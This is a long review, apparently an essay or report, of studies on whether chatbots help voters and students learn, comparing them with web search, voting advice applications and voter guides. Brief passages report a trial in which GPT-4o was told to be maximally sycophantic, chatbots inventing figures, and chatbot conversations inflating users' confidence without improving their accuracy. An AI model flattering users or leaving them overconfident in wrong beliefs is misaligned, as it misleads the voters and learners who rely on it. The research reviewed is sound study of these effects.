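In a separate trial with no search group, another 1,711 people used GPT-4o. For some, the researchers gave the chatbot the user's opinions and told it to be as sycophantic as possible. For others, they told it to argue for one side using only accurate information. Neither instruction detectably changed how far people believed the true and false statements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, describes all 2,858 participants as having used either a chatbot or a search engine, but the comparison between the two comes only from the 1,147 people in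 the first trial.

### What "no difference" means

The estimated difference is 0.02, with a 95% Bayesian interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To calculate this interval, the researchers started with loose assumptions about which values were plausible and updated them using the data. If those assumptions and the model are right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies within the interval.

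Zero is well inside the interval, so the trial gives no good reason to think that either tool is better. But the interval is wide compared with the average gain of 0.26. A difference of −0.09 would be about a third of that gain and a difference of 0.13 would be half of it, so the data are consistent with people learning noticeably less or noticeably more from a chatbot than from a search engine.

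The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the difference is negligible, the whole interval would have to fall inside this range. It extends beyond the range on both sides, so the test is inconclusive. The researchers mistakenly argue that an interval enclosing the range supports "no difference".

The researchers' better argument is that a statistical model that accounted for which tool people used predicted their ratings no better than one that ignored it. This is a reason to prefer the simpler model, but it doesn't narrow the interval. "As effectively" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and "with no detectable difference" would be more accurate.

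The Institute's conclusion that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse" is much better supported. Even at the bottom of the interval, the chatbot group would have gained about 0.2 from its research. The trial is therefore good evidence that hallucinations don't cancel out what people learn, at least for the beliefs it measured.

The score could reflect only beliefs about the 16 listed statements. If a chatbot invented a figure for the cost of asylum hotels and the user believed it, the score would not have changed unless the figure was relevant to one of those statements.

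Some of the statements are also doubtful. The researchers counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but renewables supply about half of the UK's *electricity* and a much smaller share of its energy. A participant who learned this from the chatbot would have lost marks for answering correctly. Mistakes like this affect both groups, but they make any real difference in accuracy between the tools harder to detect.

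### Compared with looking nothing up

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments, one about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. They assigned people in nationally representative samples to use ChatGPT, use Google or answer without any help. People who used ChatGPT learnt more than those who had no help, and about as much as those who used Google. They were also confident in what they had learnt, about as confident as the Google users.

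Taylor and Richey also report that people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than people who used Google. This is surprising given the lack of other differences, and the British trial showed no comparable advantage, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The group without help makes these experiments especially relevant to young people who are not very interested in politics. Google is the right comparison for a student who would otherwise have read three articles about crime, while a student who would have read nothing should be compared with the group without help, which did clearly worse than the chatbot users. But the experimenters told people to look the subject up, so the experiments don't show whether having a chatbot makes a student more likely to look up crime rates in the first place.

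### Arguments on both sides

People can know facts about a political dispute without understanding the arguments. A student might learn how much rents have risen and still be unable to give one argument against rent controls. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) tested their hypothesis that chatbot users come away with fewer new arguments and weaker reasoning than web search users.

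The researchers gave each of 194 people one of four statements, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms or that social media is good for society. Participants listed arguments for and against it, researched it with a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, then listed arguments again and explained their own position in a few sentences. The researchers counted the new arguments in each person's second list and scored each explanation from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and up to two for the perspectives it mentioned.

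Chatbot users gave 2.77 new arguments on average, and search users gave 2.58. Their reasoning scores were 2.82 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the expected disadvantage did not appear.

A difference between chatbot and web search users could still exist. The researchers had wanted 202 participants, enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one. The published standard errors imply that chatbot users could plausibly have given anything from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. The count also includes any new argument, sound or not, so a student who picked up a bad argument from a chatbot would score as well as one who found a good argument on a website.

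The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments people gave beforehand from the number they gave afterwards, but dropped this measure when they saw that most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments. The change was sensible, although changing a measure after seeing the data weakens a test a little. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring. A researcher rescored 20 of the responses by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed closely.

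Chatbot users in this experiment spent eight minutes on the task, and search users spent five and a half. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that people may have spent longer with the chatbot because they found it more engaging, or just because its replies were long. In the British trial, chatbot users were slightly quicker. Given these mixed results, chatbots may not save time on every kind of political question.

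Participants who already held strong views gave fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used. First-time voters who haven't made up their minds may therefore do better, though the researchers present the pattern only as something for later work to investigate.

### What the user puts in

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) looked for large differences between users that averages can hide. It examined 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot about issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment. The chatbot acted as a tutor, using only news articles that the researchers supplied and asking open questions to make people think. Participants took the same knowledge test before and after each conversation, and also rated how confident they were in their understanding.

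Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge, but only for some people, including those with high *political efficacy*, meaning they felt able to understand politics and take part in it. The length of the conversation made no clear difference among people with low political efficacy or among those who used few words that suggest reflection, such as "realise" or "think".

If this holds for teenagers, long conversations would be least helpful to those who already doubt that they can follow politics. But the researchers did not assign conversation lengths, so people may have kept talking because they were learning a lot. Counting words is also a crude measure of thought, since "I think" is often just a polite way to begin a sentence.

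When explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies, people's confidence rose more, but their knowledge did not. The overall association between explanation and knowledge was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations improve knowledge by getting users to engage mentally with the subject. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of that indirect effect, which is statistically significant but negative, meaning that more explanation went with smaller knowledge gains through mental engagement.

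*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between confidence and knowledge in an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Some participants got political information from a chatbot and others got the same content as a plain list. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learnt more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Since the content was the same, the conversation itself seems to have made people overrate what they knew. Taylor and Richey found no such difference in confidence between ChatGPT and Google users, perhaps because people who search the web for themselves also feel that they have learnt something.

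### Whether the knowledge is shallower

A person can pass a test straight after using a chatbot and still understand the subject only superficially. The main evidence for this concern is Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), a set of seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Participants learnt about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or web search, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the summaries reported shallower knowledge.

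In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), the evaluators found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that searching forces people to find sources, compare them and combine the information, while a ready-made summary does this work for them. The summaries might instead have contained less information, so the researchers ran an experiment with 1,979 people in which both groups saw the same facts, as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes. The summary group still gained shallower knowledge, which makes the alternative explanation much less likely.

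Adding links does not seem to solve the problem. In another of the experiments, with about 800 people, only about one in four of those who got chatbot answers with links to web pages clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

These results could be compatible with those of *Search or Chat?*, although they seem to conflict. With more than 10,000 participants, Melumad and Yun could detect much smaller differences than an experiment with 194 could. The experiments also measured different things. A person can list three arguments about school uniforms without understanding the issue deeply, whereas writing useful advice takes detail and effort. Some of the difference in the advice may therefore reflect how hard people tried. PsyPost points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so people who would be affected by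 the results might try harder.

It is also unclear how well the gardening results apply to politics. Growing vegetables takes practical know-how, whereas a voter mostly needs to know what is true and what the choices are. The argument about effort probably still applies, because a student who reads the Conservative and Labour pages on housing has to work out where the parties disagree, while a chatbot does that for them.

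*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) compared the habits of people who learnt about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google. Participants kept a diary of how they learnt, and the Google group added "-ai" to each search to remove Google's AI-written summaries. On the final test, the ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on average and the Google group scored 12.86.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT users learnt less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Worse, only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, compared with 21 of the 40 assigned to Google. So many people dropped out that the groups may have lost the similarity that random assignment was meant to provide.

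The diaries are more useful than the scores. Google users described checking information against another source in 19% of their entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users. Google users mentioned choosing sources for their credibility in 31% of entries, and ChatGPT users never did. About a third of ChatGPT entries began with a narrow or personal question, such as how much protein the writer should eat for their height and weight, compared with 4% of Google entries.

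In politics, a narrow start could mean asking "Which party would cut my rent?" instead of "What do the parties say about rents?" That first question is reasonable, and a personal answer may hold a teenager's interest longer. But it leaves out homeowners, people on waiting lists and anything else the student didn't think to mention. The student could learn about these by checking another source.

### Whether it lasts

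Most of these experiments tested people within minutes, while an election may be weeks away. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from Jaidka and colleagues, who studied fact-checking in the United States, India and Singapore. The first round included about 4,000 people, and the researchers matched 2,142 of them to answers from a second round a week later.

Participants saw real photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 parade supporting Donald Trump in an Amish part of Ohio, with a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants then got links to sources, some read an explanation, and some talked to a chatbot that took them through a series of checks before giving its verdict. A control group got no correction.

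Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the control group at judging which claims were true. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The groups given links or a written explanation showed no significant improvement. The difference between the chatbot and written explanation groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the chatbot worked better than the written explanation. All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share the false claims.

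A week later, when participants judged claims without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Its scores had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the control group, which would put them slightly below their expected level without any correction. But this estimate falls just short of statistical significance, and the American results show no consistent decline. The safest conclusion is that the chatbot's small benefit did not last, and it is too early to say that the chatbot did lasting harm.

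The chatbot was meant to teach people a method they could use on new claims. There is no sign that it did, though one short session is a weak test of whether it can teach a skill. A school lesson on checking sources would ideally include practice without the chatbot. Jaidka and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment in which talking to a chatbot about news improved people's accuracy while they had access to it. Four weeks after losing access, they were less accurate than at the start. Only 67 people completed that experiment.

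People may retain facts learnt from chatbots better than skills. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), people learnt about recycling or public transport from a chatbot, a text-based game or an essay, and took a five-question quiz a day later. The chatbot group averaged 2.93 correct answers, the game group 2.60 and the essay group 2.07. The differences were not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that people forget what a chatbot tells them faster than what they read.

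### How far this applies to teenagers

Neither the British trials nor *Search or Chat?* included anyone under 18, and neither reports its results by age. In the British trials, 18.75% of participants were aged 18 to 25. If the share was the same in the trial that included search, that would be about 215 people. An interval based on them alone would be more than twice as wide as the one for the whole sample, extending roughly 0.25 either side of the estimate. That is as large as people's entire gain from doing the research, so even a published breakdown would have provided very little information about young adults.

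Jaidka and colleagues found that age predicted how well people judged claims, whichever group they were in. They did not report whether the chatbot helped younger people more or less than older ones.

The adults in these experiments also differ from a typical 16-year-old in education and political experience. More than half of the participants in the British trials had a degree, as did nearly nine in ten in *Search or Chat?*, where most participants lived in South Africa. Years of following politics help people spot a chatbot's mistakes, but they also help people choose good search terms and recognise a reliable site. A teenager could therefore do worse than an adult with both chatbots and search engines, and it is hard to guess which gap would be larger.

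Researchers have compared chatbots with web search for teenagers learning other subjects. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026) did so with secondary-school pupils studying computer science. Researchers could use the same design to study how pupils learn about the parties' policies on rent.

Payment and set tasks probably make the results look better than teenagers' ordinary use would. The British participants spent about nine minutes on each topic because it was their assigned task. In the German study of how people word political questions, nearly a third of participants asked nothing more about an unfamiliar topic after the first answer. A teenager who reads one answer and moves on will probably learn less than the trial suggests. But a teenager who is about to vote and faces a rent rise may care much more about the answer than a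 paid volunteer does.

The tools have also changed. The British trial used models from 2024, and Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not study the newer chatbots that search the web. Current models are much more capable, so they probably make fewer mistakes on well-documented subjects such as prison numbers. Most young Americans now read the AI-written summaries above search results, so a student today is often choosing between two AI-written answers. The plain list of links that Mittal and colleagues had to create by adding "-ai" to searches is becoming unusual. Better models won't necessarily make learning deeper, because Melumad and Yun found shallower knowledge even when the facts were the same.

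The experiments comparing chatbots with search are limited more by their subject matter than by the age of the models. They asked about crime, climate change, vaccines or school uniforms, and none tested whether people learnt what the parties propose. Those proposals are much of what a new voter needs to know, and chatbots are more likely to get them wrong. Trials of chatbots restricted to official documents come closer to testing this kind of learning. For example, *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested Californians on the measures they were about to vote on.

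## Trials of chatbots built to inform young voters

A chatbot built for young voters has to improve on voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that many young voters already use. Researchers tested two of these applications on people aged 16 to 30 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Only one measurably improved participants' knowledge of where the parties stand, and the improvement was small.

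### What ordinary voting advice applications teach

Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge*, report an experiment from April 2024, two months before Belgian elections in which 16- and 17-year-olds had to vote for the European Parliament for the first time. Some participants used De Stemtest, a tool for voters of all ages, others used De Jongerenstemtest, a version for young people, and a control group used neither. The tools were not yet public, so the control group could not have tried them at home.

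Both tools asked users what they thought of 35 policy statements, then showed how closely each party matched their views. The youth version had more statements about young people's lives, such as student jobs and free menstrual products. It also explained the current situation, defined difficult terms and gave arguments for and against each policy, in a colourful format that users could swipe through. The general tool also offered background information, but as plain text that users had to open.

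Afterwards, participants said whether each of the seven largest Flemish parties supported or opposed six proposals. "Don't know" counted as wrong. Matthieu and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer at 28% in the control group, 28% after the general tool and 30% after the youth version. The youth version therefore added about one correct answer out of 42. On the three proposals that had appeared in the youth version, the estimates were 22% for its users and 19% for the control group.

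Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain this effect, although it could have produced one this small. About 86% of the control group appear in the analysis, but only 64% of those assigned to use a tool, because they had an extra survey to complete. If the most motivated people were the ones who finished, they would have scored higher even without a tool. But users of the general tool had the same extra survey and showed no gain. The experiment can't show which feature of the youth version helped.

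The same panel of young people did better on a more abstract test, which asked them to classify a fictional party as left-wing or right-wing from a description of its views. Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), in *Vote advice applications increase young users’ ideological knowledge*, found that participants who had used a voting advice application did this more accurately, especially if they had used the youth version.

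Knowing what "left-wing" means lets a voter guess a party's position on an issue they have never looked up, though the guess can be wrong. In Matthieu and colleagues' control group, 8% knew where the socialist party Vooruit stood on helping more people to migrate safely to Europe, and 64% gave the wrong answer. Many of those 64% probably assumed that a socialist party would take the usual left-wing view.

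A meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, also found only modest knowledge gains from voting advice applications, according to *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, a paper on online influence. Matthieu and colleagues note that randomised experiments tend to find much smaller gains than surveys of people who chose to use a tool. Those people were often already more interested in politics.

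### How a chatbot answers from a closed set of documents

Most of the chatbots in these trials retrieve information from documents their developers chose in advance, not from the open web. These might be party platforms (the American term for manifestos), speeches and voter guides.

In a typical system, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. When a student asks "What do the parties say about rents?", the software converts the question the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. A paragraph about "the cost of housing" can match even if it never mentions rent. The language model then receives the question and the chosen passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages. If no passage fits, the chatbot should reply that it has no information.

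This avoids several problems with searching the web. If a landlords' association's website isn't in the collection, it can't appear above a party's own policy, and the developers can read every document before anyone uses the chatbot. They can also have the software search each party's documents separately, so a long platform doesn't fill the results and leave out a short one.

The software may still pick a passage about mortgages instead of rents, and the model can add a claim from its training that appears in none of the documents.

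### The VAA Bot

The main evidence on young voters comes from the VAA (voting advice application) Bot, which Semra Sevi, Donald Green, Yamil Velez and colleagues tested in the United States. They published the results in the journal PNAS in December 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), they argue that ordinary voting advice applications may mostly attract people who already follow politics and have settled views. Sevi also considers many of them static and off-putting because they are long questionnaires.

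The VAA Bot instead talks with users about the issues they care about most. A user worried about student debt could ask what each party proposes, then ask what a term in the answer means. Macdonald (2026), who interviewed Sevi for the University of Toronto, reports that the chatbot retrieves its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

The researchers ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not identify with a party. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 presidential election. Participants' knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. Chatbot use had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

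A gain of 13 points, such as from 50 correct answers out of 100 to 63, is large for a single tool. The Flemish youth version raised scores by about two points, but the two results are hard to compare because Flemish participants had to place seven parties on proposals that the researchers had picked, while the biggest American gain was on issues that the participants had picked. People probably pay more attention to answers about something they care about, and the United States has only two main parties to learn about.

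The 4-point gain on other issues is useful because people vote for a whole platform. It may have come from answers that mentioned related policies, or from participants working out a party's general outlook and guessing its other positions. If they were guessing, the gain is less reliable, because a party's position on one issue may not fit its general outlook, as with Vooruit on migration.

### Why party preferences hardly moved

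Sevi suggests that young Americans may learn what a party stands for and still not want to align with it because politics in the United States is so polarised. She thinks Canadians might respond differently, and plans to adapt the chatbot for Canadian high schools. If Canadian pupils did move closer to a party, polarisation would become a more plausible explanation, but the difference could also arise because the pupils were younger, used the chatbot at school or had more parties to choose from.

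Many participants may also have already known enough to tell which party they agreed with. A young American who cares about abortion, for example, probably knows which party is closer to her view. The chatbot can teach her the details of both parties' positions without changing which one she agrees with.

Another possibility is that people moved in opposite directions. If 50 users move towards the Democrats and 50 towards the Republicans, average support for each party stays the same. Researchers can detect this by measuring *congruence*, which is how close a party's positions are to a voter's own, weighted by how much each issue matters to the voter. But opposite movements can't explain why the chatbot had no effect on whether people came to support any party, because new Democrats and new Republicans would both be counted as new supporters.

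Users may also need help turning what they learn into a choice. An ordinary voting advice application adds up the user's answers and ranks the parties. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran experiments with one during the 2024 UK general election and found that it moved people's party preferences in line with the advice they received. Sevi describes the VAA Bot as deliberately neutral and says it does not persuade. If users have to add up the positions themselves, many may not do so.

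It could also be that people choose a party for reasons other than its policies, such as family loyalty or dislike of the other side. Sevi acknowledges that researchers have long argued this, but says her team's findings show that "issues do matter". The results seem to fit the older view better, because participants learnt where the parties stood on the issues they cared about most, but this made little difference to which party they preferred.

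The experiments may also have missed a small effect. If half of the 2,000 people in the largest experiment used the chatbot, a shift of two or three percentage points in voting intention, which is enough to decide a close election, would be hard to tell apart from chance.

Polarisation and prior knowledge are probably the strongest of these explanations, but we can't tell them apart from the published averages. Researchers could start to do so by looking only at participants who had been wrong about which party was closer to their own views. If these people learnt the truth and their party preferences still didn't change, prior knowledge would not be the reason.

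### BallotBot, and the difference between finding and knowing

Party loyalty matters less when people vote directly on a law. In November 2024, Californians voted on measures to raise the minimum wage, to let cities extend rent control and to increase penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Ash and colleagues built a version of BallotBot for each of these three measures and tested them on 1,463 California voters. The voters' average age was 38, so this was not a study of young people.

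Half the participants used BallotBot and half used a digital copy of the state's official voter guide. BallotBot drew its answers from the same guide, so both groups had access to the same facts. The full guide has 144 pages, with four or five on each measure.

Participants answered five questions about one measure with their chatbot or guide open beside them, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. When the answer was in the first page or two of the guide, BallotBot did not help. On questions that required reading further, its users got 89% right, compared with 76% in the guide group. They also answered these questions about seven seconds faster.

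Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. This is mostly because they gave fewer wrong answers, rather than because they became better judges of their own knowledge. Errors on the harder questions fell by slightly more than half, and so did confident errors.

These results show that people can find facts more easily with a chatbot, which is useful to someone filling in a postal ballot at home. They are not evidence that people learnt the facts. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were survey questions that participants had pasted in. A week later, 1,169 participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or guide, and both groups got about 66% right.

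Participants could use their chatbot or guide during that week, but only about one in seven did. BallotBot users who went back to it scored nine percentage points higher on the quiz than those who didn't. People who went back to the guide did not score significantly higher, but they gave better reasons for how they planned to vote. This resembles Melumad and Yun's finding that ready-made summaries lead to shallower knowledge. The comparison is weak, though, because participants chose whether to return, and those who returned to BallotBot were older and more often Democrats than those who didn't.

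BallotBot seemed to make people more curious. When Ash and colleagues invited participants to look up a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 45 seconds on it and guide users spent 25, though both groups were equally likely to find an answer. At the end of the survey, 12% of BallotBot users clicked through to another measure, compared with 7% of guide users. The chatbot's novelty may explain some of these differences.

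### A voter guide tested against people's usual sources

Few people would read an official guide unprompted, so a fairer test of a chatbot's everyday use is to compare it with whatever they would normally read. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial that made this comparison with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The chatbot based its answers on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan online encyclopedia of American elections. The comparison group used their preferred source of election information.

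People who used the chatbot felt less hostile towards the other party's supporters and said they were more likely to vote. Their choice of candidates also matched their policy preferences more closely. This suggests that information can improve people's choices even if neither party gains overall.

The contrast with the VAA Bot may come from what people were choosing. American ballots cover many offices and measures, and most voters know far less about candidates for minor offices than about the two main parties. A few facts could easily change a vote for a minor office.

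The published summary, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), emphasises that participants also considered the chatbot accurate and unbiased. Their opinion is evidence that they liked the chatbot, but not that its answers were correct.

### The German and Dutch chatbots

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial that gave 331 people a chatbot before the 2024 European election. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with written instructions but no retrieval, so its information about the parties came from the model's training. Users first asked whatever they liked about the election. The chatbot then presented about ten policy statements, explained how users' answers compared with the positions of parties they had selected, and ranked those parties.

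Participants found the chatbot clear and informative, and liked its simple language. But the trial had no control group and relied on self-reported learning, so it can't show that anyone knew more afterwards. Although the median age was 30, 88% of participants had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of German voters, so the trial reached few newcomers to such tools. Participants were also well to the left of centre on average, and left-leaning users may be less likely to notice or mind if a chatbot leans left.

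Many participants did not fully trust the chatbot, because it gave no sources and they knew that language models make things up. Zhu and colleagues had left out retrieval because they wanted to study the conversation, and retrieval might have affected how truthful or biased the chatbot seemed. That choice makes sense for research on how people use a chatbot, but a public tool would need sources.

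Dutch researchers wrote every answer given by the chatbot in *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022). The chatbot is part of a voting advice application and helps users understand its statements. If a statement proposes a binding referendum, for example, the user can click a button to learn what that is or what the current law is. Users can also type a question. The software tries to recognise what the user is asking and returns the matching prewritten answer, so it can't hallucinate, though it can return the wrong answer.

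In an online experiment with 229 people, those who had the chatbot answered more factual questions correctly and felt better informed than those who used a plain questionnaire. But the two versions looked quite different and no election was near, so Kamoen and Liebrecht's team ran further experiments before the Dutch election of November 2023. In these, they added the chatbot to a copy of the StemWijzer, a leading Dutch voting advice application.

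One of these experiments took place in a laboratory with 149 university students. Kamoen, Liebrecht and colleagues (2024) reported in a conference summary, *Hi voter, I can assist you*, that students who had the chatbot felt better informed to vote. These students also gave fewer neutral or "no opinion" answers, which suggests that they understood the statements better.

The full results, reported in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026), are less encouraging. They cover 93 of the students, leaving out those who had to click to open the chatbot. Students with the chatbot answered an average of 3.11 out of seven factual questions correctly, compared with 3.02 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the chatbot group felt better informed to vote, with an average rating of 4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72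 for the other group.

With so few students, the experiment can't rule out a true gain of up to about half a question. But the researchers found the same pattern among 144 people recruited in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops. Those with the chatbot thought they had learnt more, but their test scores were not significantly higher. Such a tool could therefore make young people more confident about their vote without teaching them much.

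The chatbot format seems to add little. Before the 2024 European election, Kamoen and colleagues compared the chatbot with ordinary buttons that opened the same information on the page. The 159 participants rated the two versions about equally and did equally well on the factual questions, but they opened more information with the ordinary buttons. The Flemish youth version also explained its statements without a chatbot. A well-designed questionnaire with clear explanations might therefore provide much of the benefit people hope to get from a chatbot, at least for questions its designers can predict.

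### Whether these tools get people to vote

The chatbot trials disagree about turnout, whereas the meta-analysis of ordinary voting advice applications found that they increased it.

| Source | Tool | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Chatbot using Ballotpedia | People's preferred source | Intention to vote | Higher |
| Ash and colleagues | BallotBot | Official voter guide | Whether people said they had voted | No significant difference |
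| Kamoen and colleagues | Scripted chatbot | Questionnaire without a chatbot | Intention to vote | No significant difference |
| *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* | Voting advice applications, 22 studies | Varies by study | Turnout | Higher |

The VAA Bot is missing from the table because its "voting intention" result is probably about whom people planned to vote for, not whether they planned to vote. The earlier version of the paper refers to vote preferences.

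Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Someone who has just used a voter guide may sincerely say they will vote, then not do it. BallotBot's researchers asked participants after election day whether they had voted, which is a better test, although people also overreport voting. Only 913 of the original 1,463 participants answered, and those who didn't were about four years younger on average.

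The comparison groups also differ. If BallotBot and the official guide both encouraged people to vote, the trial would show no difference between them. Stanford's comparison group may have used sources that did less to encourage voting.

Many participants were also going to vote anyway. In the BallotBot trial, 93% of the guide group said they had voted for president. The Dutch students without a chatbot rated their intention to vote at 6.4 out of 7, which left almost no room for a chatbot to raise it. A chatbot could have more effect on 18-year-olds who are unsure about voting, but these samples included few of them.

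There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot gets young people to vote. A convincing trial would recruit young people who rarely vote and then check official records to see whether they voted. This is possible in the United States, where states record who voted.

### Who chooses the documents, and what the chatbots cannot answer

The choice of documents a chatbot uses can favour one side. California's voter guide has some protection against this because state officials provide the summaries and impartial analysis, and each measure's supporters and opponents write their own arguments and rebuttals. BallotBot's researchers only had to decide which measures to cover.

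Sevi's team had more to decide, because a party gives many speeches and they don't always match its platform. A chatbot that draws on a speech to party activists may describe a more hardline position than one that draws on a televised debate. Sevi says that retrieval avoids misinformation by grounding answers in real sources. Retrieval makes invented policies less likely, but parties write platforms and speeches to win votes, so a chatbot can report a platform accurately and still repeat an exaggerated claim about how much a policy cut rents.

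For the Flemish questionnaires, party leaders supplied the official positions, and the researchers checked them against the manifestos. This makes researchers less likely to misread a policy, though parties can still present unpopular policies favourably. The Dutch team gave equal numbers of arguments for and against each statement, up to three on each side, so that users would not simply favour the longer list. This prevents one kind of slant, but it can make a one-sided debate look balanced.

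The people who supply a chatbot's information may also help to evaluate it. Stanford's team includes Ballotpedia's director of technology operations and the chief executive of VoteMate, a non-profit that built an election chatbot. The team plans to compare VoteMate's chatbot with leading general chatbots on accuracy and neutrality. The results would be more convincing if people with no connection to VoteMate graded the answers.

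A chatbot limited to a fixed set of documents also cannot answer many questions. BallotBot responded to about 11% of messages by saying it had no information. The guide probably did not cover some of these questions, and for others the software may have failed to find the relevant passage. Each version covered only one measure, so the rent control version could not explain the minimum wage proposal.

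The Dutch chatbot had more trouble with typed questions. It correctly answered 48% of the students' questions and 28% of the questions people asked before the European election. Most users clicked buttons instead, and they typed a question for only about 1% to 3% of statements. A modern language model would recognise far more of these questions, but it would still need a document containing the answer.

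Party documents are also a poor source for some things that matter to a new voter, such as whether a candidate is honest or whether a party kept its last promise on rents. They may not cover what a minister said yesterday. It is better for a chatbot to admit it has no answer to such questions than to guess. But a student who gets that reply may ask a general chatbot instead, perhaps even for the kind of voting recommendation that *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tests.

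## What students learn when they study with a chatbot

Most of the experiments on political learning tested adults, often for only a few minutes. Studies of schoolwork have tested teenagers and university students in real courses, sometimes for a whole term. These studies mainly cover maths, science and programming, but asking a chatbot to explain an equation is similar to asking it to explain rent controls, because in both cases people are teaching themselves with a tool that will also do the work for them.

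### Better work without more knowledge

Suppose a pupil uses a chatbot to write an essay comparing the parties' housing policies. The essay gets a high mark, but a week later the pupil can't say which party wants rent controls. The chatbot improved the pupil's *performance*, which is the quality of the work while help is available, but did not produce *learning*, which is knowledge or skill that remains once the help has gone. To measure learning, researchers have to test pupils without the chatbot, preferably after a delay.

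Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that many studies confuse better performance on a task with learning. They discuss a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 69 studies. It set out to measure learning and reported a gain in "academic performance" of 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about three quarters of the comparison group. Yan and colleagues think this gain probably reflects success on the task rather than learning. In another study they cite, undergraduates gave each other better feedback with an AI assistant's help, but the improvement shrank when they lost the assistant.

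The same problem affects research on programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learners, with 1,069 participants in total. The average gain in exam scores was 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Three of the studies let students keep using AI during the exam, and this was the most influential factor that Maier and colleagues examined.

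A large trial at Bocconi University in Italy measured only performance. According to the university, 1,053 first-year students worked on a practical assignment, some with ChatGPT, some after training in causal reasoning, some with both and some with neither. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved the quality of the work and the training broadened students' ideas. Those given ChatGPT could use it during the assignment, so their better work doesn't show that they knew more afterwards.

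### Giving answers and giving hints

The best-known school experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025), did test pupils without the chatbot. It took place in maths lessons at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades, roughly 14 to 17 years old, took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another used a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer.

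According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who used a textbook, but scored 17% lower on a later test without the chatbot. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and did no better or worse on the test.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean the hints improved learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the hint-giving chatbot was very successful.

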